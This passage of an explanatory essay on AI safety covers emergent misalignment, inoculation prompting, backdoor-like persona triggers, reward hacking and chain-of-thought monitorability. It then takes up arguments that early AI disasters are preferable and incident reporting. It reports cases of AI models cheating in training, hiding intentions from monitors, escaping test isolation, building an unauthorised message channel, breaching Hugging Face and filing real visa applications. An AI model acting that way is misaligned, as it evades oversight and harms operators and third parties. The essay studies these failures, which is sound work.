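Changing the training prompts gave the most mixed results. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misbehaviour if the user in each example requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this on the standard questions. But when they wrapped the questions in similar classroom language, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

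Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with one fixed instruction. Developers put a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every bad example during training, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to behave badly only when given that instruction.

The misbehaviour largely stays away, but other instructions can bring it back. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction also misbehaved under harmless ones, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same harmless instructions did not cause misbehaviour in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code.

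Dubiński and colleagues found that training meant to suppress an unwanted persona could leave behind a prompt that triggered it more often than before. The training data contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the resulting models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. The researchers then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs. When they put the instruction back, however, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the twentieth century, only that sentence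 or a close paraphrase revived the persona.

Inoculation also complicates testing. A model that always saw an instruction in training is in an unfamiliar situation when the test omits it, and that change alone may explain some of the apparent improvement. Riché and nielsrolf make this criticism in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), after examining seven versions of the technique. In a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, the instructions that best prevented misbehaviour also triggered it most strongly when he used them again.

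### Cheating on coding tasks

All these experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning on hand-picked examples. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a more realistic case. Their models learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The models then misbehaved more broadly, as models trained on insecure code had.

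Dubiński and colleagues write that ordinary safety training in the study then removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled the training chats. On some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task instead of answering a question, up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained. A developer who tested only chats would have concluded that the problem was gone. This is stronger evidence of masking than the 0.41%, because the remainder was much larger and because agentic tasks are a more ordinary use of these models than odd formatting requests.

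Inoculation prompting worked better, reducing emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But the researchers evaluated the models without the inoculation prompt, so the results don't show how the models would behave with that prompt or a similar one. In another version, which failed, the researchers added an instruction permitting cheating to finished attempts at the tasks, then fine-tuned a model on the result. The model still misbehaved, especially on agentic tests.

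Dubiński and colleagues looked for reasons the technique worked in one setting and not the other. They trained models on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned responses after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. This is relevant because models in reinforcement learning also learn from their own attempts. Qwen3-32B, however, showed no such improvement. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers also suspect that cheating on a coding task is a milder fault than the ones they studied, and so easier to explain away.

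A small fire leaves less fuel for the next one, but a model that earns a reward in training through a minor reward hack becomes more likely to cheat again and can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Developers who tolerated minor cheating in the hope of avoiding something worse would make that outcome more likely.

Developers can still let failures happen in tests and study them, as long as training doesn't reward those failures. The closest equivalent to a forest's dead wood is whatever taught the model to misbehave, such as bad examples or a scoring rule that cheating can satisfy. Developers can clear it by removing the examples or fixing the rule, but training the model to behave well in chats does neither.

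### Hiding the signs

Some kinds of suppression may make matters worse, rather than just leave some misbehaviour in place. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising bad intentions in this written reasoning could teach a model to stop stating them while continuing to misbehave. Clarke and colleagues reported in November 2026 that adding clean data to poisoned training data can sometimes create a hidden trigger that the poisoned data alone would not have produced.

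These two findings come closer to the wildfire paradox than most of the results on conditional misalignment. The OpenAI result fits the antibiotics lesson, since weak pressure on visible signs of misbehaviour favours misbehaviour that is harder to see. In the work by Clarke and colleagues, the supposed remedy creates the danger. Neither shows danger growing the longer suppression lasts, as it does in a dry pine forest.

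In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that the chance to read a model's reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

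Suppression is only one possible explanation for that trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend partly to general progress. As models get better at predicting text, they can solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. Monitoring could therefore get harder even if developers never penalised models for bad thoughts.

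### A low risk that may not last

When less misbehaviour is visible, outsiders have trouble judging what a good safety record means. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The more cautious wording seems right, because the standard questions in the experiments so easily missed misbehaviour that depended on a cue.

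In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

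If the models have caused no catastrophe because they cannot yet cause one, their record is weak evidence of whether training has corrected their faults, and even weaker evidence about their successors. A separate METR review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research by mid-July.

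## The argument that early AI disasters are better than late ones

If today's AI models cause little harm mainly because they are weak, a serious failure now would probably do less damage than one later. Some people conclude that preventing early failures could be a mistake. *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) sets out a careful version of this argument. The three philosophers present it as a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion few people would accept, and they find it surprisingly hard to refute.

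### The doomed climber

A rock climber is four feet up a cliff and is certain to fall before she reaches the top. She asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Cappelen and colleagues think the bystander should refuse, and that the same reasoning applies to AI.

| Premise | The climber | AI |
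|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | She will fall | A safety failure will occur |
| Getting worse | The higher she is at her first fall, the worse the expected result | The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse the expected result |
| Comparison | Chalk raises the expected height of the first fall | Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure |

If people also shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, it follows that they should withhold the safety measures. The argument still holds if a climber happens to land on a pillow or a powerful AI happens to fail harmlessly, as long as the expected harm rises with power.

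The paper defines a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The early disaster in this argument is therefore far bigger than the small shocks in Taleb's rule, and accepting it would violate his condition that errors should do little harm. Cappelen and colleagues exempt many ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, using checklists in aircraft maintenance and locking the front door, which does not help burglars become more dangerous. They also do not object to developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, unless such efforts encourage faster development of powerful AI.

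In a dry forest, putting out fires makes fuel build up. In the climbing argument, developers make AI more powerful whether or not anyone prevents failures, and preventing a failure mostly just delays the next one. The paper does mention that AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner, which is more like fuel building up.

### Replies to the argument

An optimist can deny that failure is certain, but making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait means a worse disaster. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if developers used AI's growing abilities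 to keep safety level with danger, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead.

These are reasons to expect a failure, but they don't make one certain. An example with invented numbers, not the paper's, shows how much certainty the argument needs. Suppose an early disaster does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 10. Without a safety measure, only the early disaster happens. The measure prevents the early disaster, and with probability *p* it prevents the late one too. The expected harm with the measure is 10(1 − *p*), which is less than 1 only if *p* is above 90%, so the optimist must be more than 90% confident that the measure will prevent the late disaster. If the late disaster were only twice as bad as the early one, the threshold would be 50%.

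Someone who accepts that a failure will come might try to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this faces the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be repaired. They add that limiting damage could widen the range of dates when failure might come. If each further delay adds more harm than the last, the system is fragile in Taleb and West's sense, and a wider range would raise the expected harm even if the average date stayed the same. But they give no evidence that limiting damage widens the range, and they concede that some measures would help. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would let the climber get higher but still make her fall less severe.

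A stronger objection is that the argument minimises the harm from the first disaster instead of the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, but it is clearly the right thing to do because 2,000 fewer people die in total. This problem is easy to miss in the climber example because a fall ends the climb. An AI disaster would not end AI development unless people decided to end it.

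Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen, and that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Their argument therefore depends on people learning from the early disaster. But elsewhere in the paper, they doubt that people could apply the lessons of AI failures quickly enough to keep up with AI's growing power.

Suppose, using the same invented figures, that the late disaster will happen unless people learn from the early one. Allowing the early disaster adds 1 to the total harm, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of the late one by more than 10 percentage points. The required cut would be much smaller if the late disaster were human extinction. Counting only people alive now, an early disaster that killed 10,000 people would save more lives than it took, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction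 by a little over one in 800,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and a bad reaction to the early disaster could just as easily raise the chance by more than that.

Critics have also pointed out that halting development is a safety measure, and that many people who worry about AI catastrophe support it. A halt does not let AI become more powerful before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. The argument therefore applies only to safety measures that allow development to continue, and only if they don't slow it enough to keep AI from becoming more powerful before it fails.

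### Whether people learn from warning shots

A warning shot is an AI failure serious enough to alarm people and small enough to recover from. In mid-2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments, one online commentator argued that disasters were inevitable and that it would be better if they came early. They reasoned that weaker models would do less damage and that a public disaster might alert people to the danger. But they called it immoral and irresponsible to advocate lower standards of control or rushed releases, and asked for more openness inside AI companies.

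That refusal is in tension with another part of the argument. The commentator would rather see a company release a dangerous model than use it privately to speed up its own research, where the public would not see what was going wrong. The company could address that worry without a release by disclosing what was going wrong. The commentator also admitted that the whole argument depended on an alarmed public improving the outcome, and called this assumption somewhat dubious.

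Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list warning signs that had appeared by August 2025. AI models had cheated on coding problems, tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory tests and encouraged delusions in vulnerable users. They write that the response was "a collective shrug". They expect any disaster that people survive to come from a fairly weak AI, which makes it easy to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

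Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, they think the possibility alone should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet that research continued with few restrictions. Shocks can produce a strong response, but it is often one that somebody already wanted. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore advise preparing a response now instead of waiting for a disaster.

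They also doubt that AI companies could learn much from a failure even if they tried. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and rebuild it. They complain that AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. The experiments on conditional misalignment support part of this complaint, but researchers learned from those experiments, without a disaster, which remedies hid the misbehaviour.

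### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

Some incidents now get more than a "collective shrug". In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

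There had been smaller warnings. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed that a model was exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and that models had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Their repairs happened to wipe out the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the models had built another one. The message board was a symptom of the models' tendency to cheat, which the repairs did not address. That tendency had grown during training because some of the cheating earned rewards.

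OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. Staff must now pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. A different unreleased model, Astra, had reached a level of hacking ability at which the company's own policy required a pause. The incident therefore doesn't fully explain these changes.

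OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law that the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its models had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The company announced a pause in training its most advanced models the next day, and on 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

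Nobody knows whether these steps have made a later catastrophe less likely. Better monitoring resembles the chalk in the climbing argument because it lets a company continue to build more powerful models, while the pauses slowed development. But the incident is evidence that an early disaster isn't necessary, because it led to substantial changes without anything close to 10,000 deaths. OpenAI could have learned with even less harm, since it found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests.

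### When small failures become routine

People can also learn from small failures that failure is harmless. Sociologist Diane Vaughan called it "normalization of deviance" when an organisation comes to treat breaches of its safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened. Her main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, people who wanted a delay had to prove the launch was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and all seven astronauts died.

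In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the same conditions exist at AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend. Safety teams may find problems that the people who decide on releases never hear about, and outside oversight is weak because companies largely set and enforce their own limits. OpenAI's failure to act on the signs in May fits this account, since the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

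A tolerated failure can thus add to the danger by making people more willing to accept the next one. This tolerance is one of the more plausible equivalents of fuel in AI, because it can grow with every incident that ends well. But it grows when people let failures pass, so it is not a reason to permit more of them.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they can't prove normalization is under way, since the full evidence usually appears only after a disaster. Companies could also be changing their safety policies because they have learned something. The paper suggests checking whether the changes follow new information about safety, which would point to learning, or moves by competitors, which would point to normalization. OpenAI's pauses look more like learning by this standard, though a few months is too short to show a trend.

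Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued against deliberately causing AI failures, which someone might consider because people learn so unreliably from unplanned ones. A staged disaster would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and the public could dismiss it as a stunt once its origin became known. It could also grow beyond what its planners intended, as some prescribed burns have.

### Fixing the problems that people can see

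Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, raises a related worry about repairs that really work. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, such as a willingness to help terrorists. Solving that problem may therefore lead to an earlier release, leaving less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little to prevent catastrophe, or may even make it more likely, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

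This argument has the same structure as the climbing one. In both cases, the safety measure removes something that would have stopped people from going further, but it does not create the danger that remains.

A reader of the post doubted that visible problems stop anyone. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler in 2025. Dai replied to a similar objection by narrowing the claim to problems that are likely to delay a release. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such problems exist.

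Dai also mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a hidden one. For example, researchers who learn to align current models may gain the knowledge and skills they need to align models far more capable than people. Dai questions how promising that route is, and asks whether even less visible problems deserve attention first. The answer will differ from problem to problem, but leaving a known fault in place is a poor way to delay a release, because if leaders release the model anyway, its users get the fault as well as the hidden problems. Publicising the hidden problems could delay a release without exposing users to the known fault.

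### Learning without accepting the harm

Studying failures in tests avoids harm only if the failures stay within the tests. The Hugging Face incident began in a test that was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards that protect its public products.

Near-misses offer another source of evidence. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The guidance asks companies to preserve evidence, find root causes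 and strengthen controls before restarting a system, and it sets up ways for them to share what they learn with the government.

Such reports could describe episodes like one in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode itself, and other developers can now check for the same behaviour with very little effort.

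Companies have reason to keep quiet, because a candid report can be used against them in court. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modeled on the US aviation system. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early. It also proposes mandatory near-miss reports and mandatory independent investigations of the most serious cases.

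The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under this rule but that future incidents may not be. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, whereas California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU rule does not require an independent investigation, nor does it require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

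A duty to report also has no effect until the company notices the failure. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October.
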